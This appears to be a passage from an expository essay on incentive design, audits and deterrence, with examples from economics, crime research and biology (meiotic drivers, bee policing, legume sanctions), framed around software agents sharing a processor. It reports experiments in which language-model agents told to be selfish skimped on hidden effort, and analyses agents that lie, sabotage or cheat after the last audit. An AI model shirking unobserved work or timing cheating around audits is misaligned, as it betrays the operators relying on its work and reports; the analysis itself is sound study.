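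With these figures, the problem would disappear if work cost $4 or less. Holmstrom's theorem covers effort that agents can vary by small amounts, and in that case the problem never disappears. At the efficient level, the last bit of effort costs an agent exactly what it adds to output. Deterring all n agents from skimping on that last bit would require total pay to fall by n times the loss in output.

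The team can solve the problem by letting money go to an outsider, such as the operator. The operator could pay each agent $11 if the job reaches its full value of $36, and nothing otherwise. An agent that shirks then saves $6 but loses $11. Holmstrom concluded that firms whose owners are partly separate from their workers have an advantage over partnerships, because an owner can run a scheme in which the workers' pay does not add up to the value they produce. However, the scheme punishes innocent agents along with the shirker, and an agent that expects another to shirk has no reason to work. The operator also keeps $24 if one agent shirks but only $3 if everyone works, so it could afford to bribe an agent to stay idle.

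### Rules that cannot cover every case

Sometimes nobody can write rules detailed enough to make honesty the best move. Economists call a contract *incomplete* when its terms do not distinguish between situations that call for different actions. For example, three agents might agree to cap their use of a shared processor but find no wording that allows for real emergencies without also allowing for invented ones.

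Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026) prove in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* that, under such contracts, every mechanism available to the designer leaves a *cooperation gap* above zero, whatever combination of fines, bonuses and restrictions it uses. The gap is the average difference, across situations, between the highest total payoff that agents could achieve and the total payoff in the best Nash equilibrium that the rules produce among self-interested agents.

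The theorem makes the strong assumption that every available mechanism sometimes leaves agents in a situation where no best joint action is an equilibrium. The conclusion follows almost immediately, since the best equilibrium in such a situation must fall short. Most of the substance is therefore in the conditions under which the assumption holds. Huang and colleagues give two, both for dilemmas in which defecting is dominant. One is that some defection leaves the same evidence as cooperation. The other is that payments and penalties are capped below the gain from defecting. They acknowledge that the assumption fails if contracts can cover everything, or if payments can be unlimited and depend on the right outcome. Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, omit this qualification when they cite the theorem as showing that no mechanism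 can close the gap "under incomplete contracts".

Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole challenged the importance of incomplete contracts in 1999. They argued that people who cannot describe future events may still be able to forecast their payoffs, and can write a contract in terms of those payoffs. The parties must commit never to renegotiate, and other economists doubt that real parties could do this or reason well enough to use such a contract.

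Huang and colleagues propose to close the gap with *prosocial* agents, each of which maximises its own payoff plus λ times the group's total payoff. In the team of three with equal shares, working leaves an agent $2 worse off but raises the group's total by $6, so an agent works if λ is at least one-third. Huang and colleagues prove that the best joint action becomes an equilibrium if λ is large enough, provided that no agent can gain from a deviation that leaves the group's total unchanged. The agents must also know enough to identify that action, so prosocial agents can make up for information that the contract ignores only if they have that information themselves.

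The paper also reports experiments with five language models, including GPT-5.4. In one experiment, pairs of agents played a prisoner's dilemma in which each also chose how much effort to put in. Software enforced the contracts they wrote, but the contracts could not depend on effort. Agents told to maximise their own payoff cooperated 82 per cent of the time, but they reached the best joint outcome only about 40 per cent of the time because they skimped on effort. Agents told to maximise the group's payoff nearly always reached it. In a version without hidden effort, the difference between the two groups shrank to 16 percentage points, which could have been due to chance.

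These results fit the theory, but they depend heavily on the instructions. The researchers told the "selfish" agents to be selfish. Models with neither instruction reached the best outcome 87 per cent of the time under the same contracts, and 9 per cent without a contract. Huang and colleagues also warn that a single selfish agent can cause a prosocial group to collapse.

### What honesty costs when the rules work

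To get honest reports, an operator has to leave some of the gains with the agents that hold the information. Economists call the gains the agents keep *information rents*. When A pays $7 for a slot it values at $10, its rent is $3.

An operator that wants the money for itself can reduce rents only by giving up good outcomes. Suppose a single agent wants the slot, which has no other use, and the agent's value for it is equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $12. If the operator gives the slot away, it creates $6 of value on average and the agent keeps all of it. No mechanism the agent would join voluntarily raises more money than a fixed price of $6, which the agent accepts half the time. The operator then collects $3 on average and the agent keeps $1.50. The remaining $1.50 is lost because the slot stays empty whenever the agent values it at less than $6. The operator bears such costs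 every night, even if the agent would never have thought of lying.

Badly chosen rules add to the waste. In another experiment by Huang and colleagues, AI agents fished from a shared pond and could write binding contracts that limited the catch. They often set the limits far below what the pond could sustain and rarely raised them later. When the fish stock regrew at a fixed rate, groups with binding contracts caught less in total than groups with no contract.

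### Ways around the limits

Many of the impossibility theorems are much less restrictive in narrower settings. With more traders, for example, an operator can get honest reports by giving up only the least valuable trade. Suppose three sellers value their slots at $1, $3 and $5, and three buyers value a slot at $10, $8 and $6. If all of them traded, the total gain would be $15. Under a rule like the one Preston McAfee proposed in 1992, the operator excludes the $5 seller and the $6 buyer and uses their reports as prices. The other buyers pay $6 each and the other sellers receive $5 each. Honesty is a dominant strategy because agents that trade cannot influence their own price, and the excluded agents could trade only at a loss. The operator keeps $2, and the group loses only $1 of the possible $15.

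Other ways to avoid the impossibility change the assumptions about what agents want or when they commit. Garratt and Pycia, in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, show that the impossibility for two traders depends on assuming that a dollar matters equally to an agent in every outcome. If agents dislike risk enough, or if their wealth affects their choices enough, efficient trade is possible without a subsidy. Agents might also commit before they know their own values. The owners of A, B and C could join a sharing scheme for a year, expecting to gain overall, and accept that on some nights they would rather have stayed out. The payments that d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet designed would then balance the budget without making anyone unwilling to join.

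An operator can also settle for approximate honesty. In a large market, one agent's lie barely moves the price, so the agent gains little from it. This is more reassuring when the agents are people, who may not bother to look for a gain of a few cents, than when they are software that can search with little effort and trade thousands of times a day. Bayesian incentive compatibility has a different weakness, which is that it depends on what agents believe about one another.

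Holmstrom's theorem already requires only a Nash equilibrium, so weakening the equilibrium concept does not help his team, but better evidence about effort does. *How to share it out* (2017) shows that a team can achieve efficient effort and still divide all of its output among its members if pay can depend on a ranking of their efforts, even an imprecise one.

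## How does the threat of an audit and a penalty keep agents honest?

An operator that cannot remove the gain g from cheating can still deter it by making the expected fine at least as large as the gain. If an audit catches a cheat with probability p and the fine is F, the condition is pF ≥ g. Frequent audits with small fines can therefore deter cheating as well as rare audits with large fines. Audits use up resources, while fines only transfer money, so the cheapest policy seems to be a tiny chance of an enormous fine.

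This argument comes from *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), the classic economic analysis of law enforcement, first published in 1968. On the shared processor, agent C could gain $32 a night by lying about its need. Suppose an audit costs $50 and always exposes a lie. Auditing one claim in ten costs an average of $5 per claim and requires a fine of $320, while auditing one in a thousand costs five cents per claim and requires a fine of $32,000. An agent that cares only about its average result finds lying equally unattractive under both policies.

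Becker wanted to minimise the total loss from crime, meaning the harm that offences do plus the cost of catching and punishing offenders. The best policy usually leaves some offences undeterred, because preventing them would cost more than the harm they do. It also favours fines over prison where offenders can pay, because the money from a fine goes to someone else, whereas prison harms the prisoner and costs the taxpayer money.

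The case for rare audits depends on how agents feel about risk. An agent that dislikes risk fears a rare $32,000 fine more than a frequent $320 one, which strengthens the case. An agent that enjoys risk fears the rare fine less, so cutting audits and raising fines in proportion would make it cheat more.

### Why fines cannot grow without limit

An agent cannot pay more than it has, which economists call *limited liability*. If C owns only $1,000, a fine of $32,000 takes only $1,000, and at one audit per thousand claims C loses an average of $1 per lie. To deter C, the operator has to audit at least 3.2 per cent of claims. If C owns only $20, no fine can outweigh a gain of $32, even if the operator catches every lie. Taking back the stolen time as well would help, but the operator would still have to catch about 62 per cent of lies. The operator can make sure there is something to take by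 requiring a deposit in advance.

*A Note on Optimal Fines When Wealth Varies Among Individuals* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1991) shows that when some agents are richer than others, the best fine is generally less than everything the richest own, and may be less than what most agents own. An audit rate high enough to deter poor agents also applies to rich ones. If the fine then took all their wealth, rich agents would follow a rule even when breaking it would do more good than harm, as it might in an emergency.

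Agents can also hide their wealth to avoid a fine. In *Optimal Fines and Auditing When Wealth is Costly to Observe*, the best fine for lying about wealth equals the fine for the original offence divided by the chance of a wealth audit. If the original fine is $300 and the operator audits one in four claims of poverty, the fine for a false claim is $1,200. But an offender with $600 would still gain by claiming to have nothing, because a one-in-four chance of losing $600 costs it $150 on average, less than the $300 fine.

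Very large fines for small offences can also leave no room for a heavier penalty to deter worse ones. Suppose an agent owns $1,000, the operator catches 5 per cent of offences, and every offence costs the offender all it owns. The average penalty is then $50. Exaggerating its need would gain the agent $32, and crashing a competitor's job would gain it $60, so the agent crashes the job. The operator cannot raise the penalty for sabotage, but it can cut the fine for exaggeration to $400. Exaggerating then brings in $12 on average and sabotage only $10, so an agent that can commit just one offence chooses the less harmful one. Economists call this *marginal deterrence*, and *law, public enforcement of* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2008) treats it as one of the extensions of the basic theory.

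Heavy penalties can also make punishment less likely. Becker notes that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is very severe. Eighteenth-century English law set the death penalty for many lesser crimes, but the authorities seldom carried it out. If raising the fine from $320 to $32,000 meant that only one in 200 of the agents caught had to pay, the average penalty would fall by half. A larger fine also gives cheats more reason to spend money hiding evidence. And it treats equally guilty agents very differently, since one liar in a thousand loses $32,000 while the others lose nothing. Becker allows that a society might count this inequality as a loss in itself.

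### Punishing the innocent

The calculations so far assume that an audit never accuses an honest agent. Suppose instead that an operator checks 10,000 agents, 1 per cent of which are cheating. The check flags 95 per cent of the cheats (95 of 100) and 2 per cent of the honest agents (198 of 9,900). About two thirds of the flagged agents are honest, even though the check is right about 98 per cent of the time.

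As deterrence improves and fewer agents cheat, a larger share of the flagged agents are innocent, so the operator has more reason to doubt each flag. If only 0.1 per cent of the agents cheat, the same check flags about 200 honest agents and nine or ten cheats, so more than 95 per cent of those flagged are innocent. If 10 per cent cheat, only 16 per cent of those flagged are innocent.

A second check on the flagged agents can greatly reduce the share who are innocent. If it has the same error rates as the first and its mistakes are unrelated, it flags about 90 cheats and four honest agents in the original example, so about 4 per cent of those flagged twice are innocent. But mistakes are often related. For example, both checks may flag an honest agent with an unusual workload. Complaints from other agents are also noisy evidence, so penalties based on them can fall on honest agents too.

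False alarms also weaken deterrence, because honest agents are sometimes fined too. With these error rates, an agent that is always checked pays 0.95F on average if it cheats and 0.02F if it does not, so only the difference, 0.93F, deters cheating. To outweigh a gain of $10, the fine must rise slightly, from about $10.53 to about $10.75. But an honest agent now loses about 22 cents on average each time. Checking one agent in a hundred and fining $1,075 keeps that average the same but concentrates the loss on a few honest agents, and may ruin them. Honest agents may leave if they can.

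### The inspection game

Becker assumes that the operator chooses an audit rate and sticks to it. But if every agent is honest, audits waste money, so the operator is tempted to stop. Agents that foresee this will start cheating again. Game theorists study the problem with the *inspection game*, in which an operator decides whether to audit while an agent decides whether to cheat.

Suppose that cheating gains the agent $10, and that a caught agent keeps the $10 but pays a $50 fine to a third party. Cheating does $20 of harm to the operator unless the operator audits in time to undo it, for example by restoring files that the agent damaged. An audit costs the operator $2. In the table, the first number in each cell is the operator's payoff and the second is the agent's.

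| | Agent is honest | Agent cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **Operator audits** | −2, 0 | −2, −40 |
| **Operator does not audit** | 0, 0 | −20, 10 |

No cell is stable. If the agent is honest, the operator prefers not to audit, but without an audit the agent prefers to cheat. If the agent cheats, the operator prefers to audit, and the agent then prefers to be honest. In the only equilibrium, both choose at random, each with probabilities that leave the other indifferent. The agent is indifferent when the chance of an audit times $50 equals $10, so the operator audits 20 per cent of the time. The operator is indifferent when the chance of cheating times $20 equals the $2 cost of an audit, so the agent cheats 10 per cent of the time.

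Doubling the fine to $100 halves the audit rate to 10 per cent, because a 10 per cent chance of a $100 fine is enough to offset the $10 gain from cheating. The cheating rate stays at 10 per cent, because the operator's costs have not changed. With fewer audits, slightly more cheating succeeds, so the average harm from missed cheating rises from $1.60 to $1.80. Average spending on audits falls from 40 cents to 20, so the operator's total loss stays at $2.

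*Finite population dynamics resolve the central paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) describes the general paradox that, in equilibrium, neither the size of the penalty nor the gain from crime affects the crime rate. The rate depends instead on what the operator loses and gains by auditing. If an audit cost $1 instead of $2, cheating would fall to 5 per cent. The paradox would disappear if the operator kept the fines, because larger fines would then give it more reason to audit.

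An operator does much better if it can commit to an audit rate in advance. Suppose it announces that it will audit 21 per cent of the time and cannot go back on this. Cheating would then gain the agent $10 but cost it $10.50 on average, so the agent is honest. The operator spends an average of 42 cents on audits and suffers no harm, compared with a total loss of $2 before. Commitment eliminates cheating at the original fine, whereas doubling the fine without commitment did not. A larger fine is useful once the operator is committed, because a $100 fine lets it deter the agent by auditing just over 10 per cent of the time. Becker's trade-off between audits and fines therefore holds only for an operator that will keep auditing agents it expects to be honest.

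The game can still be counterintuitive when the inspector commits to a strategy by moving first. *Another Surprising Result from the Inspection Game* (Andreozzi, 2004) finds that, in this version, giving the inspector stronger incentives to enforce the law increases the number of violations.

The operator also has to be careful about what agents can observe. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) analyses an inspector who has a fixed number of visits to spread over a longer period and an opponent who can count them. One possible application is the theft of nuclear material, where the last theft needed for a bomb may be the most valuable. If the inspector can commit to a random schedule, the opponent obeys the law as long as any visits remain.

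After the last audit, however, nothing deters the agent. Suppose the operator in the example above has one audit for two nights. It should audit on the first night with probability one in six, according to von Stengel's formula. The agent then gains about $1.67 on average, whether it cheats on the first night or waits and cheats on the second night only if the audit has already been used.

The operator could instead make a separate random draw each night, with a 21 per cent chance of an audit. This takes an average of only 0.42 audits over the two nights, yet it deters the agent completely because the agent never knows it is safe. The operator must be able to carry out two audits if the draws require them. If it can manage only one, it could choose the night by tossing a coin and keep the timing secret, so that the agent would face an even chance of an audit each night.

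### Choosing whom to audit

An operator can reduce the number of audits further by using the agents' reports to decide which agents to check. Economists study this as *costly state verification*, a term from Townsend's (1979) *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets With Costly State Verification*. In Townsend's model, only the owner knows how much it has, and others can find out only if somebody pays for a check.

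Suppose a lender funds a project that will earn $2, $6 or $10, each equally likely, and only the borrower sees the result. The lender could ask for two thirds of the earnings, which is $4 on average. A borrower who earned $10 would then want to report $6 or $2, and one who earned $6 would want to report $2. Without random audits, the lender has to check every report of $2 or $6, which is two cases in three. It could instead ask for a fixed repayment of $5 and take everything if the project earns less. This also brings in $4 on average, but the lender has to check only when the borrower says it cannot pay, which is one case in three. Townsend offers this as one explanation for why so many loans take the form of simple debt, with a repayment that does not vary with the borrower's success.

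The lender can do better still by checking only some of the borrowers who say they cannot pay. In *Samurai Accountant*, Border and Sobel (1987) work out the best random audits for an authority that wants to collect money from people whose wealth it does not know. In their scheme, people who report more wealth pay more and are less likely to be audited. The authority audits low reports more often because people can gain by understating their wealth but not by overstating it.

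Their best schemes also give money back to agents after an audit. Suppose rich agents have $100 and poor agents have $40, and the operator wants to collect $50 from each rich agent and an average of $20 from each poor one. An audit always reveals the truth, and the operator takes everything from a liar. If poor agents pay a flat $20, a rich agent that claims to be poor pays $20 without an audit and $100 with one. To make lying cost at least as much on average as the honest payment of $50, the operator has to audit 37.5 per cent of the agents that claim to be poor.

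Now suppose that each agent claiming to be poor pays about $28.57, and the operator refunds the whole amount if an audit confirms the claim. With a 30 per cent chance of an audit, a poor agent still pays $20 on average. A rich agent that lies pays $28.57 if it is not audited and loses its $100 if it is, an average of $50, so it gains nothing by lying. The refund reduces the audit rate from 37.5 to 30 per cent because only honest agents can collect it, which lets the operator charge more when it does not check. In 1989, Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png extended the theory to agents that dislike risk, and again found that audits should be random and that the operator should reward agents it finds to be honest.

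Under such a scheme, the operator faces the same commitment problem as in the inspection game, because every agent it audits has told the truth. If it judged its auditors by how many cheats they caught, it would conclude they were useless and dismiss them, and rich agents would then start claiming to be poor.

An operator with too few auditors to deter all lying can set a cutoff, audit reports below it just often enough to deter false ones, and ignore reports at or above it. Agents with more than the cutoff then report exactly the cutoff, so the operator collects no more from the richest agent than from one that just reaches it.

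### Evidence from people

Tax collection is a good test of deterrence because the authorities can easily check some kinds of income but not others. In Denmark, employers and banks report wages and interest directly to the tax authority, so a taxpayer who omits either is almost certain to be caught. The authority relies mostly on taxpayers' own reports for other income, such as earnings from self-employment.

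Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or unable to cheat*, ran an experiment with a representative sample of more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and did not audit the other half. The following year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen taxpayers in both groups. The audits found almost no evasion on income that third parties had reported, but substantial evasion on income that taxpayers reported themselves. Both the earlier audits and the letters led people to declare more self-reported income. Neither affected third-party-reported income, where there was little evasion to deter.

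The letters were sent at random, so their effect is strong evidence that the threat of an audit works. The comparison between the two kinds of income is weaker evidence, because self-employed people may differ from employees in other ways and auditors may miss some hidden income. Still, the difference is large and fits the deterrence condition. When p is close to one, even a modest fine outweighs the gain, and the authority gets p that high by comparing records instead of sending auditors.

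Research on crime also suggests that certainty matters more than severity. Nagin (2013), in *Deterrence*, concludes that a greater police presence consistently deters crime, whereas lengthening already long prison sentences has at most a modest effect. Nagin's later review, also called *Deterrence*, describes a study of California's "three strikes" law, under which a third serious conviction could mean 25 years or more in prison. Arrest rates were about 20 per cent lower among people with two such convictions than among people who had been tried for a second serious offence but convicted of a lesser one, but the cost of such long sentences probably far exceeded the benefit.

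Three of the other studies found no clear deterrent effect. In Richmond, Virginia, much longer sentences for gun crimes had no apparent effect on homicide. In Florida, offending did not measurably drop when people turned 18 and became subject to the harsher adult courts. In a national survey, young men reaching the age of adult responsibility raised their estimate of their chance of going to jail for car theft by 5.2 percentage points, but there was no convincing evidence that they committed fewer crimes.

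The fifth study, a randomised trial, found that people who owed court-ordered fines were much more likely to pay when they faced an imminent threat of even a short time in jail. The punishment was mild but nearly certain for those who did not pay. Nagin concludes that a penalty has to be unpleasant enough to matter, but that beyond some point, making it harsher adds little.

Nagin also argues that the certainty of arrest deters people more than the certainty of the punishment that follows. People who are arrested can lose their jobs or the respect of family and friends, whatever sentence a court imposes. In the deterrence condition, part of F therefore comes from being caught and does not depend on the official penalty. Raising p increases the expected loss from both parts, while a longer sentence increases only the official penalty.

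DNA databases provide a further test, because they make repeat offenders easier to identify but don't change their sentences. Washington Monthly reports that adding people charged with serious crimes to Denmark's database reduced their rate of later convictions by 42 per cent. The fall in offending may have been larger, since the database also makes a given crime more likely to lead to a conviction.

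Mears and Stafford (2025), in *Getting Deterrence Right*, argue that most deterrence studies examine the certainty, severity or speed of punishment separately, although every punishment combines all three. A harsher sentence, for example, may have little effect unless offenders expect to be caught. Mears and Stafford conclude that, despite many studies, the conditions under which legal punishments deter crime remain unclear.

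## Which strategy do genomes, insect colonies and mutualisms use?

In biology, a variant gains from cheating if it leaves more copies of itself than variants that do not cheat. Natural selection then makes the cheats more common, even though genes and bacteria cannot weigh a fine against a gain as a taxpayer might. Biologists can therefore ask the economists' question about a genome or a beehive: are cheats rare because cheating brings no gain, or because something stops them?

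### The even draw between genes

Most animals and plants carry two copies of each gene, one from each parent. A form of cell division called *meiosis* puts one copy in each egg or sperm, and normally both copies have an even chance of reaching any given offspring. A gene that cannot change those odds usually spreads only by helping its carrier reproduce.

Unlike a lottery that ignores what agents report, this arrangement is not strategy-proof, because some genes can bias the outcome. *Segregation Distorter* (SD), a group of genes in the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*, kills sperm that carry the rival copy of its chromosome if that copy contains a target sequence called *Responder*. This makes male flies less fertile (Chang, Handler and colleagues, 2025, *Pervasive suppressors halt the spread of selfish Segregation Distorter*), but SD gets into more than half of the surviving sperm. Biologists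 call such genes *meiotic drivers*. They belong to a larger class of *selfish elements*, which increase their own transmission, often at the organism's expense. Biologists once thought selfish elements were oddities but now find them across the tree of life (Larracuente, Gould and Dyer, 2026, *Highlighting the genetics of natural and synthetic selfish elements*).

*Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes* (Scott and West, 2019) works out when a driver, a gene that gets into more than half of its carrier's offspring, will spread. Suppose a driver reaches 70 per cent of its carrier's offspring instead of 50 per cent, but the carrier has 20 per cent fewer offspring. The driver then reaches 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 offspring for every one that a normal organism would have, compared with 0.5 for an ordinary gene, so it spreads despite harming every carrier. If the carrier had 30 per cent fewer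 offspring, the figure would be 0.49 and the driver would die out. In general, a driver that reaches a fraction (1 + t)/2 of the offspring and reduces their number by a fraction c spreads when c < t(1 − c).

A gene able to bias the draw can therefore gain by doing so, and fair meiosis is not strictly strategy-proof. The analogy is still defensible, because every proof in mechanism design assumes a list of possible moves. The second-price auction is strategy-proof for bidders who can only bid, but not for one who can also change the other bids. Similarly, fair meiosis is strategy-proof for genes that can affect only the organism's body, which is most genes. This defence does not explain why so few genes have any other move, given that mutation keeps producing new ones.

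Mendelian segregation is exact partly because it is difficult to bias. A driver has to destroy its rival without destroying itself, and SD needs three closely linked components to do this, according to *Why is Mendelian segregation so exact*. Genes close together on a chromosome usually pass to offspring together, whereas distant ones soon separate. *Modifier theory of meiotic drive* (Hartl, 1975) found that when a driver is lethal to organisms with two copies, a gene that strengthens the bias spreads only if it is linked closely enough to the driver. Genes elsewhere are harmed by the driver without benefiting from the bias. Genes that weaken the bias always become more common.

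### The parliament of genes

The biologist Egbert Leigh argued that the rest of the genome would usually suppress a gene that spreads at the organism's expense. Such a gene harms most of the others, which are so numerous that one is likely to mutate into a suppressor. Leigh called this the "parliament of genes", a metaphor that the University of Oxford traces to his 1971 book *Adaptation and Diversity*.

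Scott and West tested the argument with a model of genes that gain by distorting a trait of the organism, such as the sex of its offspring. In many species, fathers pass an X chromosome to daughters and a Y to sons, so a gene on the X can reach more offspring by killing sperm that carry a Y. Most other genes lose, because the father makes fewer sperm and has too many offspring of the more common sex.

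In the model, a suppressor spreads if it reduces the organism's number of offspring by less than the distortion does. Suppose a distorter reduces its carriers' offspring by 20 per cent, and silencing it reduces them by 1 per cent. Organisms with the suppressor have more offspring, so it spreads. The distorter then has only the usual 50 per cent chance of being inherited, but its carriers still have 1 per cent fewer offspring, so selection gradually eliminates the distorter.

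A distorter that reduces its carriers' fitness by less than 1 per cent escapes suppression, because suppressing it would do more harm than it prevented. Becker reached a similar conclusion about minor crimes. But variants that distort the trait more leave more copies, up to a point, so the distortion often grows until suppression prevents more harm than it causes.

Distorters can do harm before a suppressor appears, and the amount depends on the size of what Leigh called the *cabal*, the genes that would gain from the same distortion. If the cabal is a fraction θ of the genome, and distorters and suppressors arise at the same rate per gene, the average distortion over time is about θ/(1 − θ) of its full strength. In human females, genes that would gain from extra daughters make up about 4 per cent of the genome, so the average would also be about 4 per cent. A larger genome or a higher mutation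 rate doesn't change the average, because distorters and suppressors both arise faster by the same factor. This estimate assumes that a suppressor spreads quickly once it exists, as one suppressor of a sex-ratio distorter did when it took over a population in about five generations.

The model does not cover SD, which gains by killing rival sperm, not by changing a trait of the fly. Chang and colleagues surveyed 90 fly strains for evidence on SD. The flies could have escaped it by losing its target, *Responder*, but the survey instead found widespread suppressors elsewhere in the genome. Suppression does not always eliminate a driver. *Ancient gene drives* describes drivers that have apparently persisted at stable frequencies, potentially for hundreds of thousands of years. *The impact of local population genetic background* reports that a common suppressor only sometimes eliminated the selfish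 element *Medea-1* in laboratory populations of flour beetles.

Fair meiosis thus depends on limited opportunities to cheat and on suppression of genes that can still do so. Neither penalises a gene for having cheated. One well-studied suppressor in fruit flies destroys the RNA through which a sex-ratio distorter acts, so the distorter is still present but has no effect, which would count as prevention in an institution.

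### Worker policing

Honeybees come closer to detecting cheats after they have cheated. Workers rarely reproduce, but they can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. A worker is more closely related to its own sons than to the queen's, so selection favours laying. But egg-layers do little work, and the colony would die if every worker laid eggs.

Ratnieks and Wenseleers, in *Altruism in insect societies and beyond*, explain what fraction of workers should lay eggs if nothing stopped them. Each new egg-layer replaces some of the colony's males with its own sons, but also reduces the number of young the colony can raise. As more workers lay, each gets a smaller share of the males, and losing another worker's labour matters more. In a large colony, the two effects balance when a fraction (1 − r)/(1 + r) of the workers lay, where r is the average relatedness between workers. If the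 queen has mated once, r is 0.75 and 14 per cent should lay. A honeybee queen mates with about ten males, which lowers r to 0.3 and raises the figure to 54 per cent.

In honeybee colonies with a queen, only 0.01 to 0.1 per cent of workers lay eggs, because other workers find the eggs and eat them. In colonies that have lost their queen, this *worker policing* stops and about 40 per cent of workers lay. A colony without a queen is also dying, so work for its future is worth less, and the end of policing may not explain all of the increase.

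A comparison between species supports the same conclusion. In 2006, Wenseleers and Ratnieks studied nine species of wasp and the honeybee, and found that fewer workers laid eggs in species where nestmates killed a larger share of worker-laid eggs. In queenless colonies, fewer workers laid eggs in species where they were more closely related, as expected if shared genes reduce the gain from cheating. In colonies with a queen, more workers laid eggs in those species, because policing was weaker. Less related workers had a greater motive to cheat, but stronger policing more than made up for it.

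A worker whose egg is eaten is not otherwise harmed and can lay another, so the penalty F is close to zero. Policing works by taking away the gain. Over many generations, selection favours workers that do not waste effort on eggs unlikely to survive. With no extra penalty, policing has to catch most of the eggs.

Workers have a reason to police each other. A honeybee worker's relatedness to the queen's sons is 0.25, but its relatedness to other workers' sons averages only 0.15, so it gains when a queen's son replaces a worker's son. Across 90 species of ants, bees and wasps, workers' sons averaged 0.14 per cent of adult males in species where workers were more related to the queen's sons, and 14 per cent where they were more related to each other's sons. *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects* argues that researchers have paid too little attention to a second reason, the cost to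 the colony when workers lay eggs instead of working. Relatedness to males does not explain why policing also occurs in some species whose queens mate only once.

Colonies use prevention too. Theory predicts that about half of female honeybee larvae would become queens if they could choose. Only about one in 10,000 does, because adult workers ration the food a larva needs to become a queen. Stingless bees of the genus *Melipona* raise queens and workers in identical sealed cells, so adult workers cannot ration the food. Up to 20 per cent of females become queens, as the theory predicts without coercion. Workers kill the surplus queens, but the colony has already lost the labour those females would have provided as workers.

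As with human enforcement, cheats find ways around the controls. Some Cape honeybee workers lay eggs that escape policing, possibly because the eggs smell like a queen's. Workers of two Asian honeybee species lay eggs in other colonies that have lost their queen and stopped policing. Bumblebee workers sometimes kill their queen, which would otherwise eat their eggs.

### Do plants punish bacteria?

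Shared genes cannot explain *mutualism*, which is cooperation between species that benefits both. Soybeans and other legumes house bacteria called *rhizobia* in small root growths, or *nodules*. The bacteria "fix" nitrogen gas from the air, turning it into a form the plant can use, and the plant feeds them in return. Fixing nitrogen takes energy that a bacterium could use to reproduce. Since one plant usually houses several strains, a strain that fixed little could still get food from the plant while the others supplied the nitrogen.

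In 2003, Toby Kiers and colleagues simulated cheating by bacteria that normally supply soybeans with nitrogen. They surrounded the plants' roots with a gas mixture that contained almost no nitrogen, so the bacteria had little to supply. These bacteria reproduced about half as much as those in normal air, apparently because the plant reduced the oxygen supply to their nodules. The researchers called this response a *host sanction*.

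Weyl, Frederickson and colleagues (2010), in *Economic contract theory tests models of mutualism*, argued that the same pattern could arise without evolved punishment. They define a host sanction as a response that is a burden to the plant and exists to punish cheats. In the alternative, *partner fidelity feedback*, harm to the plant automatically reduces what the bacteria get back. The Harvard Gazette's *I'll get mine, Jack* (2010) compares a cheating partner to infertile soil, because the plant stops investing in a root that yields nothing. Weyl and colleagues found in a model that host sanctions were unlikely to evolve from scratch, and concluded that the published data on legumes fitted feedback better.

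Kiers and other researchers replied that many bacteria share one plant. This is a serious problem if feedback works only through the health of the whole plant, because cheats then share the reward for other strains' work. *Host control and the evolution of cooperation in host microbiomes* presents a model in which the share of the feedback that depends on a strain's own cooperation equals its relatedness to the other microbes in the host. If relatedness is 0.1, nine-tenths of the feedback depends on the other microbes' behaviour.

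In *Reply to Kiers et al*, Weyl, Frederickson and colleagues (2011) answered that a plant can respond to each of its parts separately, as it does when it drops a damaged shoot. Feedback can then reach the bacteria in each nodule, although a cheat that shares a nodule with honest bacteria may still escape. Weyl and colleagues also pointed out that both theories predict harm to cheats, so evidence of such harm cannot show which theory is right. Nitrogen-rich soil provides a better test, because feedback should lead the plant to shut down nodules it no longer needs, even if their bacteria are still fixing nitrogen, whereas a punishment aimed only at cheats would spare those nodules. Weyl and colleagues say that plants do shut them down.

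Part of the dispute is about words. Both sides accept that the plant may be distributing its resources efficiently, with harm to cheats as a side effect. Weyl and colleagues call that feedback, while their critics call it a sanction. Jandér, Herre and Simms (2012) also use "sanctions", but describe the harm to uncooperative partners as a by-product of sending resources where they most benefit the host.

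Later experiments have not fully settled the matter. The Molecular Ecologist's *Hosts select symbionts for greater mutual benefit, an evolutionary experiment shows* (2020) describes a greenhouse study by Rebecca Batstone and colleagues in which rhizobia became better partners over five generations of host plants. They improved even with less choosy plants, so strict selection by the plant may not be necessary. *Inhibition of rhizobial cheaters by the host Medicago truncatula* provides the best evidence for active sanctions. It found that a legume responds to cheats by activating its defences and repressing the functions that support the partnership. That looks like more than a withdrawal of food, although it could still be a net benefit to the plant by protecting it.

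Feedback also has limits. Chapman University reports a study in which legumes did best with a certain number of nodules, but the bacterial population kept growing as the number rose beyond that. Those extra nodules help the bacteria but harm the plant, so the plant has to restrict the number.

### Who pays for enforcement

Removing enforcement can show whether cheats fail on their own or are being stopped. This happens in queenless honeybee colonies and in crosses between fruit fly species, which separate distorters from the suppressors that evolved alongside them. Some of these crosses produce a heavily skewed sex ratio, revealing hidden distorters. In both cases, the capacity to cheat had survived but enforcement was holding it back. Under partner fidelity feedback, there is no separate enforcement to remove. A plant that kept feeding useless nodules would harm itself, so cheats fail as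 long as the plant acts in its own interest.

In all three cases, enforcement benefits whoever carries it out. A gene that suppresses a distorter ends up in healthier organisms, a bee that eats another worker's egg makes room for closer relatives, and a plant that starves a useless nodule saves food. None of them needs an outside reward or a commitment to keep checking after cheats become rare. A plant that used resources to punish cheats without such a benefit would face the problem from the inspection game, since its competitors could save those resources whenever cheats were scarce. Human punishment is harder to explain. People in experiments give up money to punish selfish players, and Ratnieks and Wenseleers list the reason as an open question, but suggest that punishment may be worthwhile when people meet repeatedly.

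## What must the designer know about the agents?

An institution's rules work only if their designer's assumptions about the agents are true. By contrast, natural selection produced the controls in a beehive without anyone having to understand bees.

The designer of a strategy-proof rule needs to know little about any particular agent. In the second-price auction, the operator doesn't need to know what the slot is worth to A, but it must know that A minds paying. Suppose A's owner gives it $50 a night for computing and takes back whatever is left, and A cares only about finishing its work. A then loses nothing by bidding the full $50, so the auction no longer reveals who would make the best use of the slot.

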